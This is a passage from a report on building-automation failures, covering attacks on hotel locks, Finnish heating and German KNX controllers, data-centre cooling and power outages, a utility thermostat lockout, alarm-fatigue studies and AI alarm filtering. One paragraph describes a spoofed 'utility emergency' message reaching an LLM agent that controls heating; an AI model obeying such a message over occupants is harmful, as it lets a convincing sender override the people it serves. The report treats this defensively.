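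*Hackers Use New Tactic at Austrian Hotel*, a New York Times story, reports that about a dozen guests could not enter their rooms. The two versions may be compatible, since a guest who had just arrived or had lost a card would have had no way in. The date is also unclear. Morris (2017), in *Hackers Hijack Hotel’s Smart Locks, Demand Ransom*, cites the Austrian broadcaster ORF as placing the attack at the start of the ski season, whereas the Times story describes a ransom demand that expired on 22 January.

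The hotel was full, with 180 guests, and paid the ransom of about €1,500 in bitcoin to get its systems back. The staff had no backup way to make keys, and the attackers decided when the hotel regained control. Brandstätter told reporters that the hotel would return to mechanical keys at its next renovation.

The attack seems to have disabled the computers that program the cards but left the locks working. Brandstätter explained that nobody could have been trapped because fire codes require hotel locks to open from the inside even when the system fails. The incident is an example of the protection a mechanical inside lever gives, which did not depend on anyone detecting the attack.

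### Lappeenranta

In the autumn of 2016, a flood of internet traffic overloaded the computers that controlled heating and hot water in two apartment buildings in Lappeenranta, in south-eastern Finland. The controllers restarted about every five minutes and, according to Metropolitan.fi's *DDoS attack halts heating in Finland amidst winter*, the heating never got going between restarts.

Privacy International's *As Finland freezes DDoS attack paralyses heating systems* calls this an attack designed to make the systems fail. *Tietoturvan vuosi 2016* (2017), the annual review of the Finnish communications regulator Viestintävirasto, states instead that the attackers had no interest in the heating. They were using the controllers to attack someone outside Finland, and the controllers could not handle the traffic. The regulator had its own technical information on the attack, so its account is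 the better one. That account also means that a building can lose its heating even when no one has a reason to attack it.

Valtia, the company that managed the buildings, noticed strange alarms and found that it could not log in remotely. OODA Loop's *Internet Attack shuts off the Heat in Finland* (2016) reports that a technician then went to the buildings and disconnected the controllers from the internet. After that, the heating began to work normally, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers leave Finnish residents cold after DDoS attack knocks out heating systems*, and Valtia later reconnected the controllers behind a firewall.

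Accounts differ on how long the disruption lasted. Valtia's chief executive estimated that the attack ran from late October to 3 November. The Register's *Finns chilling as DDoS knocks out building control system* (2016) says the heating was out for more than a week, while Nextgov's *Cyberattack Leaves Finnish Apartment Dwellers in the Cold* (2016) gives only 3 to 4 November. Valtia's estimate is probably the best because the company was closest to the event, but it covers the attack, not how long each flat went without heat. Metropolitan.fi reports that the maintenance staff did not recognise the cause because they had little or no training in network attacks, which must have prolonged the disruption.

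The heating did not need the internet. Valtia used the connection for remote access, but the same small computer handled both the network traffic and the heating, so a problem with the network traffic stopped the heating. Unplugging the cable therefore fixed the problem completely. If a cloud-hosted AI supervised the heating, unplugging the cable would also disconnect the AI, and the building would stay warm only if a fallback controller on site could take over.

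The Register also quotes Valtia as saying that the systems are designed to shut down for safety when they can't send alarms. If that played a part here, the designers had chosen "off" as the fail-safe state for heating in a country where November temperatures fall below freezing. Shutting down protects an unmonitored boiler but not the pipes or the residents, and a long outage can damage the building and force people to move out. Low, steady heat under local control, with a separate cut-out to protect the boiler, would have been a better choice.

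### KNX controllers in Germany

KNX is a building automation standard used widely in Europe. In October 2021, an engineering firm lost contact with hundreds of KNX devices it had installed in a German office building, including light switches, motion detectors and shutter controllers. Dark Reading reports that intruders had wiped three-quarters of the building's devices and locked them with their own password. The password feature was meant to stop outsiders from reprogramming the devices, but the intruders used it to lock out the people who maintained them.

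The firm asked the manufacturers for help, but they could not recover the password. It then went to Limes Security, a company that specialises in industrial controls, which recovered the password from a few of the locked devices. The firm had the building working again within 30 minutes of entering the password. By then, people had been running the lights from the central circuit breakers for several weeks. The intruders had set the same password on every device, and Peter Panholzer of Limes said that different passwords would have made recovery much harder.

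Wall switches ordinarily cut the current to a lamp, but in this building they were devices on the network, so the manual controls failed along with the automation and the circuit breaker was the only override left. Before relying on manual control to override a misbehaving AI, an owner should find out which switches would still work if every networked device failed. An owner can easily test the lights on a quiet weekend.

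CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published an advisory on the weakness in 2023. It repeats the KNX Association's recommendation to set the password on every project, finished or new, and to give it to the building's owner with the project documents. If the installer has already set the password, an intruder can't set their own, and an owner who has it doesn't depend on an installer who may have gone out of business. An AI agent should likewise have no tool that can set device passwords or reprogram controllers, because a single mistaken call could lock everyone out.

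Contractors' access appears in this series of attacks too. A second European firm that came to Limes believed its attackers had entered through a temporary network connection, which was installed during construction and should have been removed when the building changed hands. Owners who let a vendor connect an AI for a trial could easily leave a similar connection in place afterwards.

### What goes unreported

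We can't tell from these cases how often outsiders reach building controls, because each became public for a different reason. Some came to light because stolen cards turned up for sale, residents got cold, or a hotel manager talked to the press. Rios and McCorkle found the Sydney case while looking through the results of their own internet scans, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers hack Google's Australian office building*. The German case came from a security company that was due to present it at a conference and would not name the victims.

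An intruder who wastes some electricity, or only looks around, leaves nothing to report. The Finnish regulator Viestintävirasto found that owners of internet-connected devices rarely know about an infection, since the device often keeps working. The first sign may be a bill. The regulator's review mentions a news report that criminals had used the remote controls of Finnish ice-rink cooling systems to send text messages to paid services, and it puts the cost of this type of fraud at up to €10,000.

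Even an attack that stops a building from working may not appear in any public count. In 2021, Dark Reading described attacks on building automation as rare, though Limes spoke of a possible wave of them in the same article. A later news item, *Cyber crooks are hacking the lights and heating*, reports at least 20 affected buildings, nearly all of whose owners remain anonymous.

Counts of exposed systems don't show how many were attacked. Rios and McCorkle found more than 25,000 systems similar to Google's on the internet, and SecurityWeek later quoted them as having found 55,000 connected HVAC systems, but most of these systems may never have had an intruder. The counts can also be too low. Kyberturvallisuuskeskus' *Automaatiolaitekartoitus 2020*, a survey by Finland's national cyber security centre, missed rarer devices because its scans could recognise only certain types.

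The press also exaggerates individual incidents. Widely circulated reports wrongly said that hackers entered Target through its air conditioning, trapped guests in an Austrian hotel and set out to freeze Finnish tenants. Specialists repeat these errors too. The security writer Bruce Schneier initially reported that the hotel's guests could not open their doors, and *IoT Ransomware against Austrian Hotel*, on Schneier on Security, later carried a note about the confusion. The public record therefore probably omits some incidents and exaggerates the ones it includes.

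Better logs would help with both problems. The German system kept none, so Limes could not trace the attackers or work out what they wanted. HSToday reports that they made no ransom demand. If an AI agent had been writing to the same devices that week, the owner could not have distinguished an intruder's commands from the agent's mistakes.

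## Incident reports: failures of building automation without an attacker

Building automation also fails without an intruder. Some of the best records come from data centres, where computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Operators often publish reviews listing times, faults and attempted repairs, because customers want to know why a service stopped. In most of the failures below, someone was entitled to take manual control, and the accounts help explain why that didn't happen in time.

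### Thirteen chillers in Sydney

On 30 August 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles (29 km) from a Microsoft data centre campus in Sydney. The voltage dipped and chillers at several buildings shut down. According to Microsoft's final review, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *staffing levels are data centers at risk of unnecessary outages*, some chillers restarted by themselves, but staff had to restart 13 manually. These were on the roofs, so the team had to go from one building to the next.

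The last five chillers cooled two adjacent halls. By the time the team reached these chillers, the water in their pipes was too warm, and an interlock that protects the machines from hot water blocked the restart. Just under three hours after the voltage dip, staff began shutting down the remaining computers in the halls. That reduced the heat enough for the water to cool, and the chillers restarted 38 minutes later. The heat had damaged some storage hardware, and Microsoft did not finish restoring services until 3 September.

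iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*, which draws on the preliminary review, reports that the pumps never got the run signal that the chillers should have sent. Microsoft had a written emergency procedure for restarting chillers by hand, but found it too slow with so many machines down at once.

The preliminary review also called the night staffing insufficient, and Microsoft temporarily raised the team from three people to seven. It later explained that the three were only the people available to reset chillers, and that they would have coped if they had started with the chillers carrying the most heat. Microsoft has a reason to prefer that explanation, but its figures support it. The two halls needed four of their seven chillers, so restarting two or three of the last five early enough would probably have kept the halls running.

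Michael Hughes, who runs Microsoft's data centre operations in the region, argued that people should never have to fix what software can fix, and the company changed its chiller management system to prevent failed restarts. That makes sense when machines on several roofs need restarting within the hour, but staff still need a practised manual procedure in case the restart software fails.

### Pumps in the Netherlands

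A very similar fault occurred on 15 July 2026 at a Dutch data centre that another company runs and Google uses. Google Cloud (2026) traces it to a three-millisecond voltage drop. The chiller controller went offline and failed to signal the water pumps to restart. The chillers still had power but shut down because no water was flowing. Construction work had put the backup cooling out of use, and the hall reached 44°C in about two hours.

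Staff restored the water flow by switching the pumps from automatic to hand mode, which bypassed the failed controller. Cooling did not fully recover until 4 hours and 41 minutes after the voltage drop. Google does not say when staff made the switch, so the cause of the delay is unclear, but slow detection may have contributed. Google's engineers received an alert about the rising temperature 80 minutes after the pumps stopped, although monitoring for one of its services had flagged high temperatures within eight minutes.

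A supervisory AI could have helped this plant most by noticing early that no water was flowing and alerting someone. Better setpoints would have had no effect because the controller that should have acted on them was offline, and the AI could not have run the pumps once they were in hand mode.

### Generators in London

On 20 October 2026, a Google data centre in the London region lost power because of a mistake in the logic that should have started its generators. The building normally has two mains feeds. Staff had opened the breaker on feed B for repairs, and an underground cable fault then cut feed A. When both feeds are out, batteries carry the load for about five minutes while a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, starts the generators.

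The PLC never started them. Google Cloud (2026) found that its voltage sensors were on the utility's side of the open breaker, so they correctly measured a live feed B even though that electricity could not reach the building. The logic did not check the breaker's position, so it treated the building as having power. The backup PLC could not help because it ran identical logic and used the same sensors.

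The staff on site tried to transfer the load remotely. Their command went through the PLC, which blocked it because of the same voltage reading. They then started moving the building to a standby mains supply, but the batteries ran out before they finished.

In all three data centres, people needed more time to restore cooling or power than the building could give them:

| Site | Time until shutdown, overheating or loss of power | Time until cooling or power returned |
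|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 2 h 53 min | 3 h 31 min |
| Netherlands | 2 h 5 min | 4 h 41 min |
| London | 7 min | 1 h 1 min |

Before handing control to an AI, an owner can estimate how long the building can go without cooling and how long staff need to take over by hand. The owner can do this by pausing the cooling on a quiet day and timing both. Offices usually allow more time than data halls, because people and lights give off much less heat than racks of servers.

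In London, as with the networked light switches in the German office building, the manual control failed along with the automation. An owner who tests manual controls should also find out which sensor readings can block them. Google corrected the logic and wrote a new emergency procedure with manual steps for restarting the generators and switching supplies before the batteries run out. The on-site team practises it twice per shift. Few office building owners could afford a team to do that. Those who can't should avoid giving an AI control of any equipment that people would have to restore within minutes of a failure.

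### A cooling plant in Aurora, Illinois

Human error at a data centre stopped trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, for more than 10 hours in November 2025. CME rents space in the data centre, which CyrusOne owns, in Aurora, near Chicago. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports that staff and contractors did not follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, and the cooling system became overloaded.

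CyrusOne described the repair as "extensive and decisive steps", while CME said the first attempts made the problem worse and eventually led several chillers to fail. A confidential report on the incident supports CME's version, according to a Bloomberg story in Carrier Management (2025). The team had the authority to intervene and full access to the plant, but apparently misjudged how the plant would behave.

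The site was about two decades old and did not automate critical functions. Industry executives told Bloomberg that such sites lack automation that can override human lapses. An interlock that blocks unsafe changes of operating mode might well have helped in Aurora, but in London a similar block stopped staff from taking the correct action. A sensible compromise is for the software to block the action, show the operator which reading triggered the block, and leave a separate manual route that someone senior can authorise.

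CME also had its own fallback, a second data centre near New York, but decided against moving there because its information suggested a brief outage. It had time to prepare. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reports that the technical problems began about 12 hours before the failure took down markets, and that CyrusOne first told clients at 4:19 a.m. on 27 November. Switching to a fallback is disruptive, so people tend to wait when they expect a repair soon. Owners can guard against this by setting a trigger in advance, such as a room temperature or a number of minutes without control, at which the fallback controller takes over even if the repair seems almost finished.

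### Facebook's locked doors

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, a command meant to check the capacity of Facebook's internal network instead disconnected all of the company's data centres. An auditing program, in effect a software interlock, should have stopped the command, but Facebook (2021) explains that a bug prevented it from doing so.

An automatic safety response then made the outage worse. Facebook's address servers, which tell browsers where to find its sites, withdraw from the internet if they lose contact with the data centres. This fail-safe works when one location has a fault, because the others take over, but this time every location lost contact and all of them withdrew. Designers of building controls can make the same mistake, such as by having every air handler shut down when it loses contact with the central server.

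Engineers could not connect remotely because both the normal connection and the separate emergency one were down. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where strict security slowed their entry. Security also slowed their work inside, because Facebook had made the equipment hard to modify even in person.

It is less certain whether the outage also disabled door badges. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that employees could not enter their offices because their badges had stopped working, and Bisnow, a property news site, also says the outage affected keycard systems. Communications of the ACM cites news reports that engineers could not get into the data centres. Facebook's account doesn't mention badges. Badge failures probably shut people out of offices, while deliberate security measures slowed entry to the data centres.

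Bisnow also repeats an unnamed insider's remark that the people who could reach the equipment were not the people who knew how to repair it. An owner whose AI vendor works from another city has the same problem, because the caretaker can reach the plant room but it is the vendor's engineers who understand the controller. A mechanical key to the plant room and a printed procedure kept there for returning the plant to its fallback controller would let the caretaker act without the vendor.

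Facebook considered the slower recovery a worthwhile tradeoff for better everyday security. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to full load could have damaged electrical systems. Staff had practised large restarts in drills and raised the load gradually. A fallback controller that takes over a whole building also needs to raise the load gradually, by starting the large motors one after another.

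### Who may change the thermostat

In Colorado on 30 August 2022, occupants and the company controlling their thermostats wanted different things, whereas everyone in the data-centre incidents wanted the cooling back. Xcel Energy, an electricity company, paid customers a $100 credit and $25 a year to let it adjust their thermostats on hot days to relieve the grid. Customers could normally override these adjustments. *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (Washington Examiner, 2022) explains that the company removes that option during an "energy emergency". It declared one that Tuesday, when temperatures reached 90°F (32°C).

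One customer said the thermostat would not move from 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Others on social media reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). A limit of 79°F doesn't explain a home at 88°F, so those customers may have had a higher limit or weak air conditioning. Xcel confirmed that it had locked out 22,000 customers for hours. The television station WPXI gives the same number for the programme's entire membership, so it may include customers who never tried to change the temperature.

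Xcel replied that the programme was voluntary, which is true, but WPXI reports that this was the first such lockout in the programme's six years. Customers had learned that the override worked, and that experience probably shaped their expectations more than the terms they had accepted. A better argument for the lockout is that if everyone can opt out on the hottest afternoon of the year, the grid loses the reduction in demand when it needs it most, and a blackout would turn off every air conditioner in the area.

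Three parties can claim the right to override a building's temperature, and each knows something the others don't. The occupant feels the heat and knows whether there is a baby or a sick person in the room. The building operator knows what the equipment can handle and what other tenants need. The remote company, whether a utility or an AI vendor, has data on the grid or on many buildings. In a private house the occupant is usually also the operator, but in a rented office they are different people, and the remote company may have a contract with only one of them.

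It seems reasonable to rank the claims by the harm at stake. The remote company could reduce comfort only within a fixed range of indoor temperatures, which a local controller would enforce even if the network failed. An occupant could opt out for health reasons, perhaps giving up the payment. The operator could overrule both to protect equipment or people, and life-safety systems would take priority over all three. BACnet's priority array can represent most of this ranking, but people have to agree on it first.

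An LLM agent makes that agreement more urgent, because requests from all three parties may reach it as ordinary text. For example, a tenant might write that the room is too hot while a message that appears to come from the utility announces an emergency. The software that checks the agent's priority level should identify the sender and apply the ranking, so that a convincing message can't override the occupants. It should also tell people when it refuses a request, as Xcel's thermostats did by displaying the reason for the lock.

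### Failures without a denominator

Nobody publishes a review when the chillers restart as they should. In the Dutch incident, backup power on one of the two feeds took over without interruption, and this was reported only because the backup on the other feed failed. As with the reports of attacks, readers can't calculate a failure rate from these cases, but an owner can still check a building for the faults they describe.

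Most of the details also come from the companies responsible. Microsoft had to correct its staffing figure, Facebook's account didn't mention the badges, and the public knows the fullest account of the Aurora failure only through journalists who saw a confidential report. Operators tend to name causes they have already fixed. Their timelines are probably more reliable than their explanations, since customers can compare the times with their own records.

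None of these operators blamed a learned controller or an LLM agent. We can infer little from this about the safety of AI control, because the accounts describe faults in conventional equipment, logic and procedures, and five or six cases would be far too few to reveal a rare problem. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, but a list of cloud outages would not include smaller failures, such as an agent overcooling an office for a week.

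The same list does include outages of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, language models that developers can use to build agents. Operators of a building that depends on a cloud-hosted model should therefore expect occasional outages.

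## Studies of alarm overload in hospitals, control rooms and buildings

An override only helps if someone notices that the building needs one, and the first sign is usually an alarm. Large systems raise far more alarms than staff can investigate. Most are nuisance alarms, which require no action because nothing is wrong or the fault doesn't matter. Alarm fatigue occurs when people hear so many alarms that they respond more slowly, less strongly or not at all. It may be part of the reason Target's security team didn't respond to urgent alerts.

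Much of the research comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound all day and a missed alarm can kill. Even there, researchers have no agreed definition of alarm fatigue, as Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*. Some studies count alarms, some time the responses and some ask nurses how they feel, and a result on one of these measures doesn't establish a result on the others.

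### Two ways to miss a real alarm

People learn how often an alarm is true and adjust how often they respond. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate at which they expected alarms to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

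When most alarms are false, matching leads people to miss most of the real ones. If 5% of alarms are real and people answer 5% of all alarms without knowing which are real, they miss, on average, 19 out of 20 real ones. Students in a laboratory risk little by ignoring an alarm, though, so the experiment is better evidence that people tend to match than of how often a nurse or plant operator would respond.

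The other reason operators miss alarms is lack of time. An operator who believes every alarm still can't deal with 40 in ten minutes, even if all 40 are real. More accurate alarms reduce disbelief, but they don't solve this problem, which requires fewer alarms at once or more people to handle them.

### What one operator can handle

ISA-18.2, the American standard for managing alarms in refineries, chemical plants and similar sites, suggests limits. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a body within the Institution of Chemical Engineers, reproduces them and adds levels that it considers poor:

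| Measure for one operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | About 1 alarm in ten minutes | More than 2 |
| Busiest ten minutes | 10 alarms or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms active for a day or so | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

The first target, equivalent to 144 alarms a day, assumes that an operator needs ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five per ten minutes. The safety consultancy exida says people are likely to miss alarms during a flood. It also reports that US investigators listed poor alarm management among the contributing factors in a 2018 gas-well blowout that killed five workers in Oklahoma.

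These limits are professional judgement, based largely on the practical experience of the companies on the standards committees, according to the trade magazine *Chemical Engineering*. The magazine gives 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. *Alarm management by numbers*, from the control-system maker Emerson, treats anything under that rate as on target and calls for action only above 18 an hour. The IChemE guidance says that its figures suit large plants with a central control room and that other industries should adjust them.

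The daily figure of 144 needs a good deal of adjustment for buildings because it assumes someone is at the console day and night. An office building may have only one operator, who works eight hours and spends part of the shift in plant rooms. If all 144 alarms wait for that shift, they average 18 an hour, 50% more than the 12 an operator can manage over the long term. A building with a low daily average can still have an alarm flood. A voltage dip like the one in Sydney can stop machines on several roofs at once, and each may raise its own alarms.

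Alarms that stay on are probably a bigger problem in buildings than in refineries. At the fault rates that Crowe and colleagues found in US commercial buildings, a building with 20 air handlers and 300 terminal units would have about 98 faulty units on an average day. If each one kept one alarm active, the operator would see about 98 old alarms, against a target of fewer than five, and would have trouble spotting a new one.

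### 2.5 million alarms in 31 days

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm at 77 intensive-care beds in a San Francisco hospital in March 2013. They counted 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 per bed per day. At that rate, two beds produce more than twice as many audible alarms as the industrial target allows for one operator.

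Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 audible alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. The rate was 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, and 97% for one type of slow rhythm. A nurse who assumed every alarm was 89% likely to be false would badly underestimate the chance that a ventricular fibrillation alarm, the most dangerous kind, was real. A building operator could make the same mistake by applying a single false-alarm rate to the whole BMS.

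A few patients accounted for many of the alarms. One accounted for 45% of the alarms that the nurses checked, because the monitor was relying on weak signals from some electrodes when another electrode had a usable signal. A second patient's monitor raised 211 alarms an hour for six days, partly because the patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 and nobody had raised the limit from its default of 130. Building owners can look for the same pattern before they buy any AI. The IChemE guidance suggests starting with the "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and needlessly, since fixing a few of them removes much of the load with little work.

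Some alarms that look like nuisances are not safe to hide. More than half a million of the silent messages reported electrical noise in the heart signal, and if that noise continues, the monitor stops checking for dangerous rhythms. A sensor-fault message in a BMS deserves the same caution, because every alarm that depends on the faulty sensor may also have stopped working.

Many true alarms needed no action because the episodes behind them ended by themselves. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, there were 168 true alarms for a fast, potentially deadly heart rhythm, but only 12 of the episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, and all 12 were life-threatening. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026), from a newborn unit in Kenya, reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less.

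A short delay before an alarm sounds would remove many of these. A delay is a crude filter, but its errors are easier to predict than a trained model's. It hides problems shorter than the delay and reports longer ones late by exactly the length of the delay. A two-minute delay makes almost no difference for a room that takes an hour to overheat.

### Whether false alarms slow nurses down

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) measured those responses in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filming 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in, after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present. They compared those times with the number of alarms needing no action the same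 patient's monitor had raised in the previous two hours.

| Alarms needing no action in previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled response | General ward, modelled response |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min |

That looks like alarm fatigue, but the sample was too small to adjust for workload. A busy afternoon could cause both more alarms and slower responses.

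In a later study by the same group, however, the number of recent alarms needing no action made no difference to response time, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Only 50 of the study's 11,745 alarms needed action. Staffing did make a difference, with nurses responding in 3.5 minutes when they had one patient and 10.6 minutes when they had more than two. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for the rest. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where the researchers work, says the average response to the alarms that mattered took under one minute.

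Fewer than one alarm in 200 needed action, so nurses who responded to alarms only at that rate would have ignored nearly all of the important ones. Instead, they seem to have used what they knew about the patient and the type of alarm. An average over 50 alarms could still include a few dangerous delays, but the result is a good reason not to apply the findings about students directly to experienced staff.

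Building operators can use their judgement in the same way only if an alarm gives them enough information. In the 2015 study, the message sent to a nurse's phone contained the room number and the word "monitor". Many BMS messages are hardly more helpful. An LLM agent could add the last hour's readings, any override in force and the date of the last repair, while leaving every alarm on the screen. Operators might come to rely too much on the agent's summary, a problem studied in experiments on supervising automation, but they could still check the original alarm.

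### Trials of fewer alarms

Cutting the number of alarms is easier than proving that people are safer afterwards. In *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) installed software in a 56-bed unit to help nurses adjust alarm limits for each patient. Alarms fell, but the study only compared the unit before and after the change, and two of the researchers worked for the software's maker. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service*, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) concluded that new default limits and ordinary training were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue.

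Reviews from 2026 report similar results. In one of the nine studies reviewed in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), alarms that needed no action fell by 43%. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications and found little direct evidence that managing alarms improves patient safety.

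The best trial measured harm directly. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) studied alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling gets out of a bed or chair. They randomly assigned 18 hospital wards in Melbourne to use fewer of these alarms or none. Before the trial, hospital managers and clinicians voted on how large an increase in falls would be unacceptable, and settled on 2 more falls per 1,000 days of bed use.

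Wards that cut back on alarms had an estimated 0.22 more falls per 1,000 bed-days than under their usual practice, and the upper confidence limit was an increase of 2.00, only just inside the agreed margin. For wards told to stop using alarms altogether, the upper limit was 3.68, so the trial could not rule out an unacceptable increase. Wards met the "reduced" target in 22 of 45 monthly records and the "none" target in 29 of 45, and this incomplete compliance would tend to make the groups look more alike than they should.

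The percentages and response times from these studies don't transfer to buildings. A nurse can often check an alarm by looking at the patient, while a building operator may have to climb to the roof, and there is far more time to respond to a warm office than to a failing heart. Two findings probably do transfer, because they depend on how alarm systems work rather than on medicine. A few badly set alarms cause much of the load, and having fewer alarms doesn't prove that a system is safer. Owners could also copy the vote in Melbourne and decide before a filter goes live how many missed faults they would accept, because at that point nobody has savings to defend.

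### AI alarm sorting at Nvidia's headquarters

Honeywell tested its Forge Cognition platform at Voyager, an Nvidia headquarters building of about 750,000 square feet (70,000 square metres). Suresh Venkatarayalu, Honeywell Technologies' chief technology officer, told Lichtenberg that about 90% to 95% of the alarms in the building's security and access-control system were false, and that Nvidia had eight or nine people per shift clearing them. Honeywell trained one of Nvidia's open language models on its own engineering knowledge to separate real alarms from noise. Honeywell says this reduced unnecessary alerts related to the BMS by up to 90%.

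These figures describe different systems, so they don't show that AI removed 90% of the false door alarms. The false-alarm rate and staffing figures are for security and access control, and the reduction is for BMS alerts. "Up to" also gives the best result rather than the average, and every number comes from the vendor.

A reduction in unnecessary alerts also doesn't show how many real alarms the model hid. A filter that hid every alarm would remove 100% of the unnecessary ones. A buyer therefore needs both figures, which some researchers publish together. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* (2026), for example, reports a simulation in which a neural network cut the false-alarm rate in intensive care by 38.4% and caught 84.6% of the real events. It missed about 15% of those events, which makes the reduction in false alarms much less attractive.

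Honeywell lets operators open each alarm the model has sorted and mark whether they agree. This can reveal wrongly hidden alarms, but only if operators also open the hidden ones.

### One real alarm a day

An invented example shows why the missing number matters. A building raises 1,000 alarms a day, of which 50 are real. A filter removes 90% of the false alarms and hides 2% of the real ones.

| Per day | Without filter | With filter |
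|---|---|---|
| False alarms shown | 950 | 95 |
| Real alarms shown | 50 | 49 |
| Total shown | 1,000 | 144 |
| Share that are real | 5% | 34% |
| Real alarms answered if staff check everything | 50 | 49 |
| Real alarms answered if staff match the odds | 2.5 | 16.7 |

The filter cuts alarms to the industrial target of 144 a day, and about a third of those staff now see are real. It also hides one real alarm a day.

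Whether the filter makes the building safer depends on how staff responded to alarms before it was installed. If they answered alarms in proportion to the odds that they were real, as the students did, the filter raises the number of real alarms they answer from between two and three a day to about 17. If they already caught more than 98% of real alarms, the filter can only save labour, and staff will miss some faults they would have caught. Real staff are probably somewhere in between, so an owner should measure their response to real alarms before installing a filter. Eight or nine people per shift may well have been checking most of Voyager's door alarms, although staff can clear an alarm without investigating it.

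If staff check every alarm and take two minutes to dismiss a false one, hiding 855 false alarms saves them 28.5 hours of work a day. This is worthwhile if missing the one real alarm hidden with them does less harm, on average, than losing those hours. That is surely true for a stuck damper in a meeting room, but it may not be for a failed cooling unit in a server room.

The same reasoning gives a rule for each alarm. Let c be the cost of a needless check, L the cost of hiding a real fault, and p the chance that the alarm is real. Showing the alarm is worthwhile when

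p > c / (c + L)

If a hidden fault costs 49 times as much as a needless check, the filter should show any alarm with more than a 2% chance of being real. Ugarov et al. (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, note that there is no guidance on setting such thresholds beyond treating the two errors as equally costly. Equal costs would put the threshold at 50%, which is far too high for most equipment. A single threshold for the whole building would also be wrong, because a hidden fault costs much more in a boiler than in a meeting room.

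The result also depends on how common real alarms are. If only 5 of the 1,000 were real, the same filter would show 104 alarms, of which about 95% would still be false. Staff would have fewer alarms to handle, but little more reason to trust them.

The alarms missed at a 2% miss rate would also tend to cluster. A model is most likely to misjudge the faults it has seen least, so it may hide the same rare fault every time. It may also do worst during an alarm flood, when the pattern of alarms is unlike any in an ordinary week. Grouping alarms that share a cause would be safer in a flood, because an operator would see "power lost on the roof, 60 alarms" and could open the list.

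Operators usually get a second chance to catch a missed fault in comfort equipment, because a hot room stays hot and someone complains. The software can give them another by showing a hidden alarm again if the condition persists or worsens, whereas simple muting hides the later alarms too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) examined software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many hospitals mute repeat warnings for a time. When the analysis accounted for this muting, the model did little better than chance at identifying which patients would develop sepsis, probably because early false warnings silenced later ones that mattered. A BMS that mutes a chiller's alarms after one nuisance alarm could fail in the same way.

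False door-access alarms were very common at Voyager, but door access is one of the riskiest places to hide alarms because staff who miss a forced door get no second chance to respond.

An owner can check the miss rate faster by creating real faults on purpose, such as by propping open a door or unplugging a sensor, than by reading through hidden alarms. In the example, only one hidden alarm in 856 is real, so someone who checked 50 a day at random would find one about every 17 days. If the filter shows all n test alarms, the owner can be 95% confident that it hides no more than about 3/n of real alarms of that kind. Showing that the miss rate is below 2% takes 150 tests without a miss, spread over the kinds of fault that matter and repeated when the vendor updates the model.

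Staff cuts need similar care. If an owner cuts the alarm team from nine people to two because ordinary days have become quiet, only two people will be available to handle the alarms when the power dips.

### Fire alarms

Fire services in England attended 260,577 false fire alarms and 158,659 fires in the year to June 2026, according to *Fire statistics*, a compilation of government data by the company Fire Risk Assessment Network. Alarm equipment, rather than mistaken or malicious callers, accounted for 178,003 of the false alarms. News on the Block's *Over 56,000 emergency callouts for false alarms in purpose-built flats* reports that about 22% of false alarms in the year to March 2026 were in purpose-built blocks of flats. The official *Fire and rescue incident statistics* for the year to June 2024 put false alarms at 43% of all incidents, the same share as ten years earlier.

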